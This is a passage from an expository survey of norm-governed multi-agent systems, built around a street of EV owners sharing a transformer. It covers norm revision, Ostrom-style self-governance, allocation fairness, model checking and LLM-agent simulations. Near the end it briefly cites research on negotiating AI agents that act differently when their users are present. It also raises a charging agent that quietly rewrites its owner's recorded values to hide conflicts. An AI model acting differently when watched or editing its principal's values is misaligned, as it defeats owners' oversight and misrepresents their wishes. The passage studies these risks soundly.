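Such a norm needs no central record of everyone's behaviour, and it can change as neighbours come and go. Ajmeri and colleagues cite this study, among others, to support the view that considerate behaviour can benefit a whole system even when it is not the best choice for the individual. But D's owner has no claim against anyone if the custom fails, and whoever sets *g* strongly influences the custom. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that research on emerging norms typically assumes agents are cooperative or meet some minimum standard of behaviour. A town with many selfish chargers would probably still need written norms and sanctions.

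### Value-norm equilibrium

Both approaches can produce norms that work but don't match what people care about. Ajmeri and colleagues say a society's values and norms are in equilibrium when people can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. They don't require perfect alignment, since some disobedience can be useful. Their paper is a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiments.

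It lists six kinds of misalignment, illustrated mostly with rules on masks and vaccination. The street has equivalents for all six:

| Mismatch between | On the street |
|---|---|
| A person's action and her own values | An owner who believes in fair shares overstates her need |
| A person's action and a norm | An owner takes a place out of turn |
| A norm and a person's values | An owner who values privacy has to let her charger report its battery level |
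| A person's values and society's | The lodger puts a reliable household supply first, and the car owners don't |
| A norm and society's values | The charging queue continues after a larger transformer has made it pointless |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most owners ignore the nine o'clock deadline for declaring their needs |

Abolishing the pointless queue would help everybody, but a new norm may not help the owner who acts against her own beliefs. A count of violations would not reveal the privacy problem if she complied reluctantly.

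Existing measures mostly cover compliance and the cost of enforcement. Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures that show whether people comply out of conviction or fear, how far a norm promotes their values, and how the mismatch between the norm and those values changes over time. They suggest looking for repeated violations and open objections, because a single violation may mean nothing. They also suggest recording whether people find a norm fair or burdensome, and letting people test it through deliberate, low-risk violations that they then justify. For example, an owner might charge outside her slot on a night when the transformer has spare capacity, and explain that the rule wastes electricity.

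Measures alone wouldn't show when to act. Ajmeri and colleagues describe two tipping points. In the first, a shift in values forces a change in the norms, for instance when owners no longer trust the queue to protect them and stop declaring their needs. In the second, a norm becomes so well established that it permanently changes people's values. Nobody has worked out where these thresholds lie in a sociotechnical system, and Ajmeri and colleagues propose looking for them with mathematical models and simulations.

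Timing is difficult because the surroundings, the norms and people's values change at different speeds. The number of electric cars on the street may double within two years. The company could revise its sanctions every night, while owners' views about fairness may take years to shift. People stop trusting norms that change too slowly, and they can't plan around norms that change too fast.

A society can reduce a mismatch by revising its norms or by having its members reflect on their values. Reflection may change how someone ranks two values or reveal a preference she hadn't noticed. Ajmeri and colleagues want agents that start this process when they repeatedly fail to find an action that satisfies both the norms and their owner's values, and that consult the owner when necessary. If an owner says she values equal shares but overrides the schedule every Friday, her agent could ask her about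 it. She might decide that Fridays matter more to her than equal shares, or she might stop overriding the schedule.

Both processes are worth having. Without reflection, the organisation has to keep adjusting its norms to passing demands. If people never reconsider their values, lasting conflicts may require ever more rigid or complicated norms.

### High compliance that serves nobody

Revision fails most simply when it achieves the wrong goal. Suppose the company lengthens its bans until nobody overstates their needs. Compliance is then perfect, but it helps nobody if two thirds of a charge is too little for the journeys the owners need to make.

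Ajmeri and colleagues observe that methods for revising norms usually respond to effectiveness or compliance rather than to a mismatch with people's values. In the crossroads experiment, avoiding offences made up 40 per cent of the score. A loop that could change the norms as well as the fines might have earned those points by abolishing the norms, because without norms there would be no offences.

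The ring-road mechanism is better in this respect, because it checks whether obedience helps achieve the objectives. But those objectives were the city council's, so the loop would not detect it if residents cared more about noise than about trip times. The company could reduce this risk by also monitoring whether owners could do what they wanted, such as make the journeys they had planned.

### Loops that swing back and forth

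Delay can make an outer loop unstable even when its target is right. Suppose a ban of *s* nights leaves 60 − 10*s* per cent of owners overstating their needs. The company aims for 20 per cent, because longer bans would punish too many honest mistakes. Each month it adds one night to the ban for every ten percentage points above the target, or removes one for every ten below. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

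The ban starts at two nights, with 40 per cent of owners overstating. If the company uses the current month's figures, it adds two nights, violations fall to 20 per cent, and the ban stays at four nights. If its figures are a month old, it doesn't know that the first increase worked, so it adds two more. The ban then repeats a cycle of 2, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 2 nights indefinitely, and violations swing between 40 per cent and zero. Each adjustment follows the rule, but owners face very different penalties for the same act depending on the month.

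Halving the adjustments would make these swings die out, even with the old figures. But smaller adjustments also slow the response to real changes, such as the arrival of a hundred new cars. Ajmeri and colleagues want to use control theory, the mathematics of feedback, to find rates of change that a society can sustain. The calculation for the ban was easy only because the owners' response was known and constant. Real owners may wait to cheat until the ban is short again, or buy chargers that learn to time their cheating this way.

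The ring-road mechanism avoids endless swings by stopping once the system meets its objectives often enough and by not retrying sanctions that have failed. This works while people's preferences stay the same, but if they change, a sanction that failed earlier may now be right.

A revision loop can also keep changing a norm in the same direction. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so strict that it causes a traffic jam. Because every trip is bad even though every driver obeys, the data seem to show that the norm permits too much. Their method could then propose only stricter norms, when a more lenient one is needed. They suggest collecting data under different norms, or under none. The company could likewise try different bans in different parts of town, but some owners would then face harsher penalties than others just so that it could collect data.

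### Changing people to fit the norms

Ajmeri and colleagues write that guiding a society toward equilibrium includes "influencing the values of its member actors". This creates a risk that better measurement won't remove. Suppose residents rate the importance of a reliable household supply at 3 out of 10 on average, while the company's norm assumes 7. The company can close the gap by changing the norm to suit the residents or by persuading them to agree with it. A loop designed only to minimise the gap will use whichever method is easier, because both produce the same result by that measure.

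Persuading residents could be cheaper for a company that controls the charging app. The app could show every near-overload and never mention that a larger transformer would solve the problem. Residents might come to rate reliability at 7, and the next survey would accurately show a norm that everyone accepts, even though the company had produced that agreement.

The values might also change only in the software. An agent acts on its own record of what its owner values. If it revises that record whenever it conflicts with the norms, the measured mismatch disappears even though the owner's views haven't changed. This is a good reason to make the agent ask its owner before every change to the record, rather than let it decide when to ask.

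People's values can change under a norm without manipulation. An owner may dislike the queue at first and come to appreciate it after a winter without power cuts. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be transparent, open to audit and respectful of people's autonomy, but they offer no test for telling it apart from manipulation. One partial safeguard would be to record what people valued before a norm took effect and judge the norm by both those values and their current ones. Another would be to prevent whoever can revise the norms from controlling the information people use to judge them. Residents' support for the queue would be much better evidence that the norm suits them if they came to support it after reading independent figures on what a new transformer would cost.

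## Letting the members govern a shared resource

A company that sets the bans, surveys the residents and controls the charging app can make almost any rule look popular. One remedy is to let the four owners, instead of the company, write the rules for their street, apply them, and change them when they stop working. Some communities have run pastures, forests and fisheries this way for centuries, and since the early 2010s researchers have been turning the method into software.

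### Ostrom's principles

The street's cheap electricity resembles a common-pool resource, which Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Sustainability*, define as one that is difficult to exclude people from and that leaves less for others when someone takes a share. Game theory predicts that self-interested users will exhaust such a resource even though they all lose as a result, an outcome known as the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had avoided the tragedy without selling the resource or handing it to a central authority. Other communities had failed, and in 1990 she published eight principles that distinguished the institutions that lasted from those that didn't.

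| Principle | On the street |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | The owners list who may charge in the cheap hours |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Shares shrink when the transformer can carry less |
| 3. Those affected help to choose the rules | The owners vote on how to divide the electricity |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | One of the owners checks the others' claims |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first false claim costs a few nights, a fourth costs membership |
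| 6. Fast, cheap ways to settle disputes | An accused owner can appeal the next morning |
| 7. Outside authorities don't challenge the members' control | The electricity company accepts the vote |
| 8. Small schemes nested in larger ones | The street's scheme belongs to one for the town |

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules settle who charges tonight. Collective-choice rules settle how the owners pick the operational rules, and constitutional rules settle who has a say in that. Higher rules are harder to change, which gives people something stable to plan around. Her ideas reached computing partly through research on online communities. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* traces their use there back to Peter Kollock's analysis of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

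### Turning the principles into software

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses the first six principles as logical rules that a program can follow. It uses the event calculus, a notation for tracking which facts hold at each moment and which actions change them. Under one rule, an agent's request for *R* units counts if the agent is a member, has not already made a request this round and is not under a sanction.

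A request from an outsider or a suspended member has no effect. Making a valid request is therefore a power, in Singh's sense, that a member can lose. But the rules can't stop anyone from physically taking the resource, so the institution needs monitoring.

Pitt and colleagues defined four roles. Members request, vote, take and appeal. A gatekeeper admits new members, a monitor looks for breaches, and a head runs the votes and allocates the resource. With all six principles in force, a round goes as follows:

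1. The head calls a vote on the allocation method. Under "queue", members receive their full requests in turn until the pool is empty. Under "ration", nobody gets more than an equal share.
2. Members make their requests, and the head is obliged to allocate by the winning method.
3. Everyone takes from the pool, some of them more than their allocation.
4. The monitor checks a sample of members and reports any breach.
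5. The head suspends offenders for five rounds the first time, ten the second and fifteen the third. A fourth offence leads to expulsion.
6. A suspended member can appeal. The head lifts the sanction if the monitor hasn't reported that member in the previous 30 rounds, a rough test of whether the breach was an accident.

### How long the institutions lasted

The simulated pool held up to 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 rounds. The 100 members requested 50 units each on average, and half of the 20 outsiders stole. An institution ended when the pool ran dry or no members were left. Pitt and colleagues ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 rounds. In the harder tests, half the members took up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent took the wrong amount by accident.

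| Members | Principles | What happened | Units used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1 | All ended after about 140 rounds | 597 |
| All honest | 1–2 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All honest | 1–3 | All lasted to the end | 1,993 |
| Half cheat, some accidents | 1–3 | Four fifths ended before round 140, the rest soon after 300 | 765 |
| Half cheat, some accidents | 1–4 | Very few ran dry, but well over 50 members were expelled | 1,000 |
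| Half cheat, some accidents | 1–5 | None ran dry | 1,537 |
| Half cheat, some accidents | 1–6 | Very few ran dry, and more members stayed | 1,581 |

The agents could have used at most about 2,002 thousand units. Monitoring without graduated sanctions saved the resource by emptying the institution, because members were expelled after one accident. Appeals kept more members in, but a few institutions failed because some cheats appealed successfully and kept cheating.

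The table doesn't fully support Pitt and colleagues' conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. Honest members sustained the resource without principles 4 to 6, and a few institutions with all six principles still depleted it. The simulation also couldn't test the last two principles, because it had no outside authority that could interfere and no larger system for the institutions to belong to.

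The increase from 780 to 1,993 shows the value of reacting quickly rather than of voting. Without principle 3, an outside party chose between queue and ration by the same process as the members, but only once every 50 rounds, while the members chose every round. A central controller that reconsidered every round might have done just as well.

### Ranking members by several claims

Queuing and rationing each leave out most of what people consider relevant to fairness, such as who has contributed or who went without last time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed seven grounds on which people have claimed a share: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, social usefulness, supply and demand, and merit. He thought each was inadequate alone. In his view, dividing a resource justly means working out which claims are legitimate in the setting and reconciling them when they conflict.

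Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, turned this into a procedure. Each claim acts like a voter and ranks all the members. With four members, the first gets 4 points and the last gets 1. A member's score is

B(a) = Σᵢ wᵢBᵢ(a)

where Bᵢ(a) is the number of points claim *i* gives member *a* and wᵢ is the claim's weight. The head then fills requests in order of score until nothing is left.

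On the street, with three claims of equal weight, one night might look like this (the rankings are invented):

| Claim | A | B | C | D | Owners' votes for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has received least so far | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Has paid most towards the transformer | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Has kept the rules best | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | |

A, C and D come first and need exactly 42 kWh between them, so B gets nothing.

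The last column shows how the members adjust the weights. *Distributive Justice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) teaches a version in which each member ranks the claims by how well they served that member. A gives 3 points to the first claim, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. B ranks "paid most" first and splits the remaining points between the other two claims, because both put B last. The claims receive 8 points on average, so "received least", which is above the average, gains weight, "paid most", which is below it, loses weight, and the weight of "kept the rules" stays the same.

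The experiments used eight such rankings, three of them for different aspects of equality, and left out merit as irrelevant. Need was hard to measure because the software can observe only what members request. It therefore ranks members by their average request, smallest first. This discourages exaggeration, but it also counts against the district nurse, who really needs 21 kWh.

### Unfair nights and a fair week

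Pitt, Busquets and Riveret tested the procedure on mixed populations of honest and cheating agents. Using all the claims, with weights set by vote, was the only method that kept the group together and benefited its honest members. It was also fairer, by the Gini index, than strict rationing or fixed weights, and honest agents preferred to join groups that used it. Allocations were often rather unfair in a single round but very fair when added up over many rounds.

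The street example shows how that can happen. Suppose the only claim is having received the smallest share of one's requests so far, with ties broken alphabetically. Suppose also that needs are the same every night and owners make up a missed charge at the daytime price.

| Night | Full charge | Nothing | Gini that night | Gini so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, C, D | B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
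| 3 | B, C, D | A | 0.25 | 0 |

After three nights, every home has had two thirds of what it needed, the same as under the maximin rule. But each car has been full on two mornings out of three, while maximin would never have filled any of them. The arrangement works only if owners can tolerate an occasional night without charging and the group stays together long enough for everyone to take a turn.

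### What a false claim gains

Rotation also depends on honest requests, and so does any rule that divides electricity in proportion to them. Suppose A's owner needs 21 kWh and claims 42. The claims now total 84 kWh, twice the supply, so everyone gets half of what they claimed.

| Home | Need | Claim | Gets if A is honest | Gets if A lies | Share of need if A lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 42 | 14 | 21 | 100% |
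| B | 21 | 21 | 14 | 10.5 | 50% |
| C | 14 | 14 | 9.3 | 7 | 50% |
| D | 7 | 7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 50% |

By lying, A takes 7 kWh a night from the neighbours. If they all doubled their claims in response, everyone would be back at two thirds, and no one could tell from the claims what the homes needed.

A fairness score may not reveal A's lie. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret calculated their Gini index from the fraction of its demand that each member received. By that measure, the lie produces a perfectly equal division, because every home gets half of what it demanded. Their model has a rule against demanding more than one needs, but nobody can verify need without auditing the member's private data. The monitor can catch only members who take more than their allocation.

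Suppose the owners do allow audits. Each night there is a probability *p* that a check exposes A's lie, and the penalty is *k* nights without cheap charging. A's owner lies for 1/*p* nights on average before a check catches her, gets 21 kWh on each, and then gets nothing for *k* nights. If she goes back to lying after every ban, her nightly average is

21 / (1 + *pk*)

If she is honest, she gets 14 kWh a night, so lying leaves her worse off once *pk* is above one half. The ban has to be longer than five nights if the owners check one claim in ten, and longer than fifty if they check one in a hundred. In the 2012 experiments, a tenth of members were checked and the first ban lasted five rounds. With those settings, A's owner would do equally well by lying or being honest until her second offence.

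### What monitoring costs

Frequent checks allow short bans, but they use up the shared resource. In the 2012 experiments, each check on a member used 50 units of the pool, as much as a member's average request. On the street, the equivalent would be 15.75 kWh per check. Checking one claim in ten would then use 6.3 kWh a night across the four homes, and the share of need met when everyone is honest would fall from 67 to 57 per cent. The checks would use nearly as much electricity as the lie diverts, and the diverted electricity still charges a car.

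Pitt and colleagues found that the right amount of monitoring depends on who is being monitored (these tests had no accidents):

| Members checked each round | All members honest | Half the members cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | No pool ran dry | All ended before round 160 |
| 1 per cent | Very few ran dry | Almost 95 per cent ended before round 175 |
| 10 per cent | All ran dry before round 150 | 30 per cent ended before round 175, none later |

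The members can't know in advance which column they are in. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret describe a later experiment in which the head could order more checks after each reported breach. Without an upper limit on checks, frequent cheating drove up their number until they used up the whole pool.

Reading a car's battery level remotely would probably use almost no electricity, although the owners would give up some privacy. They could also vote for equal shares of energy, capped at what each owner needs, so nobody would gain by exaggerating their need. The ration method works in much the same way.

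A drawback of long bans is that monitors also catch honest people who make mistakes. Lewis and Ekárt, in *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems* (2017), simulated members who each kept the rules 90 per cent of the time. With a tenth of them monitored, a member could expect to be caught about once in 100 rounds. The institution gradually expelled its members and collapsed when offences stayed on the record permanently, but membership stayed high when each sanction expired after ten rounds. Expiry mattered just as much when agents were still learning and sometimes broke a rule to see what happened.

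A's neighbours gain 14 kWh a night by finding her guilty, because while she is banned the other three homes need exactly 42 kWh and all get a full charge. The software allows members to expel someone by vote, and in the 2012 version the head who imposes a sanction also hears the appeal. Both arrangements fit poorly with the legal maxim, which Pitt, Busquets and Riveret quote, that nobody should judge their own case. On the street, the lodger might be a better judge because they have no car to charge.

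### Capture and low turnout

Giving the owners a vote could transfer the company's control to just two of them. Pitt and colleagues list serving the largest request first as one method. If only A's and B's owners bother to vote, they can adopt it by two votes to none and take all the electricity every night. The simulation can't show how likely this is, because every member voted in every round, without effort, and simply favoured rationing when the pool looked low.

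Voted weights protect a minority somewhat better. Each night that C and D go without, they rise in the ranking of who has received least, which helps them as long as the claim based on that ranking still has some weight. But a majority can vote to reduce that weight. In the earlier example, B got no electricity, and in the same round the only claim that favoured B lost weight.

The obvious safeguard is a constitutional rule, such as a minimum weight for that claim which only a unanimous vote could change. The 2012 model had no constitutional rules, though Pitt and colleagues suggest adding them to limit which combinations of rules members may choose. It is difficult to decide how tight these limits should be. *Knowledge Management for Self-Organised Resource Allocation* calls the members' freedom to modify their own rules "a fundamental dilemma for systems design". The institution may fail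 if its rules can't change with conditions, but members who are free to change every rule may vote away their own protections.

Members may also keep an unfair rule because they are used to it. Kervinio, Ouvrard and Reynaud, in *Fair allocation rules for the commons*, surveyed attitudes to sharing water and found a strong attachment to historical rights. On the street, A's and B's owners might feel entitled to their places because they had always plugged in first. The survey also suggests that reasoning or a different framing can shift such attitudes, so a discussion before the vote could matter as much as the voting method.

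### Agents that vote for their owners

Having the chargers vote would easily fix turnout, and it would be necessary because nobody wants to rank three claims every evening. In *A Computational Justice Model for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Ad Hoc Networks*, Ospina and Sánchez (2025) object that repeated rounds of voting are demanding even for software, and that selfish members can exploit the scheme. They replaced part of the voting with a genetic algorithm and changed the equality claim so that inflated requests do less damage. Cooperation survived selfish agents in their simulations, but they present the model as a first step that is not ready to deploy.

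Even if voting takes less effort, an agent's vote may not express its owner's opinion. In Pitt and Mertzani's procedure, an agent backs whichever claim ranks it highest. B's charger would support "paid most towards the transformer" even if B's owner thought money shouldn't count. And if three of the four owners bought the same model and never changed its settings, the manufacturer's default would win every vote.

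Ostrom's levels suggest a way to divide the decisions. Chargers could vote on the nightly weights, which are easy to reverse, while owners voted perhaps once a year on membership, penalties and minimum weights. Inattentive owners would still need a reason to vote. Pitt and Diaconescu (2017), in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, argue that a system of connected devices contains a second commons, made of knowledge, which the same principles can govern. For C's owner, the useful knowledge might be a monthly statement that her car went without on 20 nights and that her charger had voted for the rule that caused this.

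### Losers who cannot leave

In the simulations of voted claims, a member who stayed dissatisfied for several rounds left the group. A majority that exploited the others would soon drive them out, which may be part of why the fairer groups lasted. The street, however, has only one transformer. B's owner can pay the daytime price or move house, and if she does neither, the others can outvote her for years with little loss to themselves. Expulsion is also simpler in a simulation. The 2012 program deleted any outsider caught taking from the pool, but an expelled neighbour still lives next door and can still draw electricity.

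An outside authority could protect her, though this would somewhat weaken Ostrom's seventh principle. Self-government often depends on outside authorities anyway. In Schönau, a German town where most households produced energy and a citizen-owned company managed its distribution, residents needed a change in the law before they could own their part of the grid, according to Pitt, Busquets and Riveret. A legislature that grants such a right can attach conditions to it.

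Those conditions needn't defeat the purpose of letting the owners govern. *Common Property and the Just Distribution of Power* argues that users governing a resource themselves, on equal terms, is valuable partly apart from its results. That would be a reason to let the owners vote even if a company would divide the electricity just as well. It is a much weaker defence of voting on a street where the same household always loses. A regulator could guarantee every home a full charge on at least one night in three, which the rotation shows is easily achievable, and let the owners decide the rest.

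## Testing the society and holding someone answerable

A regulator who guarantees every home on the street a full charge at least one night in three has to judge in advance whether the owners' scheme will deliver it. Formal checking can prove what a model of the scheme allows. Simulation shows how larger and more varied groups behave, and studies with people test whether real owners act as they do in the models. None of this evidence makes anyone responsible, so the regulator must also decide who has to explain a failure to meet the guarantee.

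### Proving things about a set of rules

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the tools for checking SLEEC rules. Their example is a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern calls for emergency support:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls within two minutes.
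- When the robot finds the user on the floor, it calls within four minutes, unless she doesn't agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

If she falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by minute three but must not call before minute four. Software can find this conflict by translating the rules into a model of events and clock ticks, then searching for pairs of rules where no robot could always obey both.

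*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents another tool, which checks the whole set of rules against two lists, one of things the robot must never do and one of things it must remain able to do. It marks the parts of the rules behind each problem. On this test the second rule is too strict. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would never call for help for her. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to users who are responsive, so the robot needs a way to tell whether a user is responsive. Eight stakeholders took part in a preliminary study of the tool.

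Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict over the fire by shortening the ban from four minutes to one. That works, but it means her refusal is respected for only a minute even when there is no fire. An exception for fire would have protected her wishes better. The software can show that two rules conflict, but choosing how to fix them is still a decision about her autonomy and safety.

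Some conflicts between rules depend on what has already happened. In an example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), one rule obliges a robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids opening them for 30 minutes, which is all the time left. The method checks for obligations whose remaining time is completely blocked. It doesn't cover other kinds of conflict, so rules that pass the check may still conflict.

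The last check compares the rules with the robot's design. Calinescu and colleagues imagine engineers who accidentally let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, the robot abandons the task three minutes later, and it makes the call two minutes after that, a minute late. This check covers only a model of the robot, so, like SLEEC@run.time's perfect score on generated situations, it can't show that a real camera would notice the fall.

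### A household scheme that rewarded cheating

Checking one robot's rules doesn't show whether its neighbours have a reason to break theirs. Probabilistic model checking can help. It automatically checks whether a model of a system, including its chance events, meets a precise specification (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*). Recent versions treat the parties as players in a game.

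*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2012) applied the technique to a scheme for up to seven households that share local electricity. At each time step, a manager contacts a random household, which may have a job to run. Each job costs more when more jobs are running. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts its job. Otherwise it starts the job only with an agreed probability. The scheme's inventors had simulated it and found that it substantially reduced peak demand and total cost, provided every household kept to it.

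The model is publicly available as *Microgrid Demand Side Management* from PRISM, the model checker that Chen and colleagues extended. A household running a job earns 1/*n* per time step, where *n* is the number of jobs running. Suppose one household is running a job alone and earning 1. If a neighbour ignores the limit and starts a job too, each earns 1/2. The neighbour gains the 1/2 it would have missed by waiting, and the first household loses 1/2.

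To measure this temptation, Chen and colleagues calculated

v(C) = (1/|C|) max_σ min_τ E[earnings of C]

Here C is a group of |C| households, σ is the group's plan, τ is what everyone else does, and E is the average over chance events. So v(C) is the most the group can guarantee each of its members, on average, whatever the others do. The software computes v(C) over three days of 16 time steps each.

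Households that ignored the limit, alone or in small groups, could guarantee themselves more than any larger group could by working together. This had not shown up in the inventors' simulation because all its households obeyed. Chen and colleagues then let the manager cancel one job per time step whenever the cost was above the limit, which made full cooperation the best option.

The repair fixes the incentive but may not make the system fair. In the published model, the manager may cancel any running job, including one that a household started properly before another household broke the limit. A regulator would also want a rule about whose job to cancel first and a record of who broke the limit.

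The method's main weakness is that it scales poorly. With five households, the model had 743,904 possible states, and one check took 62 seconds. With seven, it had 6,241,312 states, and a check took almost 18 minutes. Each added household multiplied the checking time by roughly four. At that rate, checking 20 households would take the same computer more than 2,000 years. Computers have improved since 2012, but checking time grows so quickly that exhaustive checking is still more practical for a street than for a town.

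### What "correct" means when people can break a rule

For the transformer, "correct" means that the load never exceeds 14 kW. The norm against overstating one's need is different, because owners can break it and may sometimes have a good reason to, so a proof about this street cannot assume that they will always follow it.

The regulator can still ask for proofs of more limited claims, such as that every home gets its full charge one night in three if all the owners comply, that no owner gains by cheating, or that breaches stay rare. Chen and colleagues tested the second claim. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) returned to the household scheme and computed restrictions that keep a selfish household's probability of ignoring the limit below 0.1 or 0.01. The restrictions apply only where they are needed to meet the bound.

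If a rule limits the number of breaches, a nurse who charges a car out of turn to reach a patient counts the same as a neighbour who cheats. Software can count breaches, but someone has to hear the reasons for them before deciding which were wrong.

The parties may also disagree about whether anyone has broken a norm, because of what Autili and colleagues call ethical uncertainty. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the patient is distressed" can be partly true. This suits such statements better than a strict yes or no, but someone still has to decide how distressed a patient must be before the robot acts.

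*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extends model checking to systems whose parties have different goals. Its method looks for arrangements that neither side would leave on its own and that give the best combined result. The combined result can be good even when one home does badly, so a regulator who cares about the worst-off home has to check that home's result separately.

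### Choosing whom to simulate and what to measure

Simulation can test larger systems than formal proof can, but it can't guarantee how they will behave. Engineers can simulate hundreds of streets, but the results depend heavily on which participants they include. They can sensibly start with the mix they expect, and should then vary the share of each type from none to all. In small markets, pricing software raised petrol margins only when every station had it, so a test with half the stations would have missed the harm. At least one test should give every home the same software, because identical agents tend to make the same mistake at the same moment.

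The measures should include the total, the lowest share and the disparity, all based on what people really need instead of what they claim. The street shows why hostile participants belong in the same test. Take the earlier case in which A's owner claims twice what she needs:

| Rule | A's claim | Total share of need | Lowest share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of claimed need | Honest | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
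| Same share of claimed need | Doubled | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Equal energy, capped at claimed need | Honest | 2.94 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Equal energy, capped at claimed need | Doubled | 2.94 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

When every owner is honest, the first rule is better for the worst-off home, but one dishonest owner is enough to reverse that. An engineer who simulated only honest owners would recommend the wrong rule to a regulator who wanted to protect the worst-off.

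Hostile participants should search for the best way to cheat, because a fixed script tests only the tricks its author thought of. Model checking can help, since computing v(C) also produces the group's best strategy. Engineers could compute that strategy for a small street, then give it to some of the agents in a simulated town. They should also test cheats who cooperate with each other and owners who make false complaints.

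Testers need to define recovery from a shock before the test begins. Chen and colleagues studied a network of sensors that had to agree on the best of three targets, starting from a state in which they all preferred the worst. They used two definitions of recovery. The first required a group of sensors to be able to bring the whole network to the best target within ten steps, with a probability above 0.9, and larger groups recovered faster. The second required the group to be able to do so on less than 0.5 millijoules of energy, and a single sensor did better than any larger group. For the street, the regulator might define recovery as every home again getting one full charge in three nights, no later than a week after a transformer fault.

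A single score can also hide why a group succeeds. *Beyond the high score* (2025) estimates separate abilities for teams of agents, such as following conventions, reciprocity and forgiveness. One team scored 0.63 for following conventions and another 0.45, although the second was at least as forgiving. These estimates are rough. The first team's forgiveness was 0.74, with a range from 0.55 to 0.95. For a street that depends on a queue, following conventions probably matters most.

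### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulated owners usually choose from a short list of actions, such as claiming honestly or doubling the claim. Agents built on language models can read the street's rules, argue about them and look for loopholes that the engineer did not list. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) suggests using societies of such agents to inform policy decisions.

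In their road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave the same choice to people and to agents, and the results are a good reason for caution. A traffic authority that tested a warning about crowding on these agents instead of on drivers would have predicted a delay of more than half an hour. It might then have withdrawn the warning, which did people little harm. The opposite error is just as possible with a different model, since other model families reacted less strongly.

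Repeating the simulation many times wouldn't expose this error, because every run of the same model has the same biases. Engineers can test how fragile a result is by changing the model, the wording and the order of the options, but they need to compare it with how people behave to know whether it is right. Until they have done so for the situation in question, simulated societies are more useful for finding ways a rule could fail than for estimating how often it will.

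When language-model agents are the real participants, however, as they would be if they negotiated charging times for their owners, a simulation tests the actual agents, though only the version used in the test. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how agents' conduct in negotiation changes with the user's presence, and warns that the misaligned behaviour it identifies could cause harm in deployed systems. An engineer should therefore test agents both with and without their owners in the conversation.

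### What people say they would do for others

The most detailed work with people concerns a shared van service in Wilson, North Carolina, which replaced the city's buses. *Prosociality in Microtransit* (Sundaresan, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ride costs $2.50 and that the service turns away many requests at busy times, although only a third of trips are shared. The usual remedy, charging more at peak times, would hurt people with no alternative. In a survey of riders, 86 per cent had no car and 57 per cent earned less than $25,000 a year. The researchers wanted to know whether riders would walk a little further or travel at another time to help someone else.

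In five focus groups with 32 riders, many said they would let someone more vulnerable go first, such as a person in a wheelchair with a doctor's appointment, and several thought a reward was unnecessary. The distance riders were willing to walk ranged from a block or two to half a mile and depended on health, rain and safety after dark. These limits are useful to a designer because a program that only counted refusals wouldn't distinguish a selfish rider from one with poor eyesight.

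Sundaresan and colleagues then built an agent that learns how far each rider will walk and which appeals persuade them. They tested it on five simulated riders, each with a set tolerance for walking in six combinations of weather and time of day. The agent did best when its reward was the distance a rider accepted multiplied by the rider's satisfaction. The competitive rider, for example, accepted 160 metres on average, compared with 77 when the reward counted only distance. Part of that gap may come from a different learning rate, which the researchers chose because it helped the first version.

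The results look less welcome when set against what each rider was comfortable with. (The tolerances below are averages calculated from the published settings, with equal weight for all six conditions.)

| Simulated rider | Average tolerance (metres) | Average distance accepted (metres) | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 175 | 160 | 62% |
| Individualistic | 205 | 194 | 64% |
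| Moderate | 233 | 207 | 73% |
| Prosocial | 258 | 298 | 99.9% |
| Altruistic | 153 | 299 | nearly 100% |

The altruistic rider, a woman in her early seventies, has the lowest average tolerance of the five riders but walks the furthest. The agent succeeds when judged by acceptance or total distance, yet it puts the burden on the person least able to refuse. Although real riders may refuse more readily than this simulated one, any trial of the agent should report how far each rider walks relative to what they can manage.

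Sundaresan and colleagues also suggest that riders might earn points for agreeing to walk, which could later bring them priority. Their prototype exempts riders with disabilities from requests to walk. Unless those riders had another way to earn points, they would fall behind in the queue for pickups at the door, even though they need them most.

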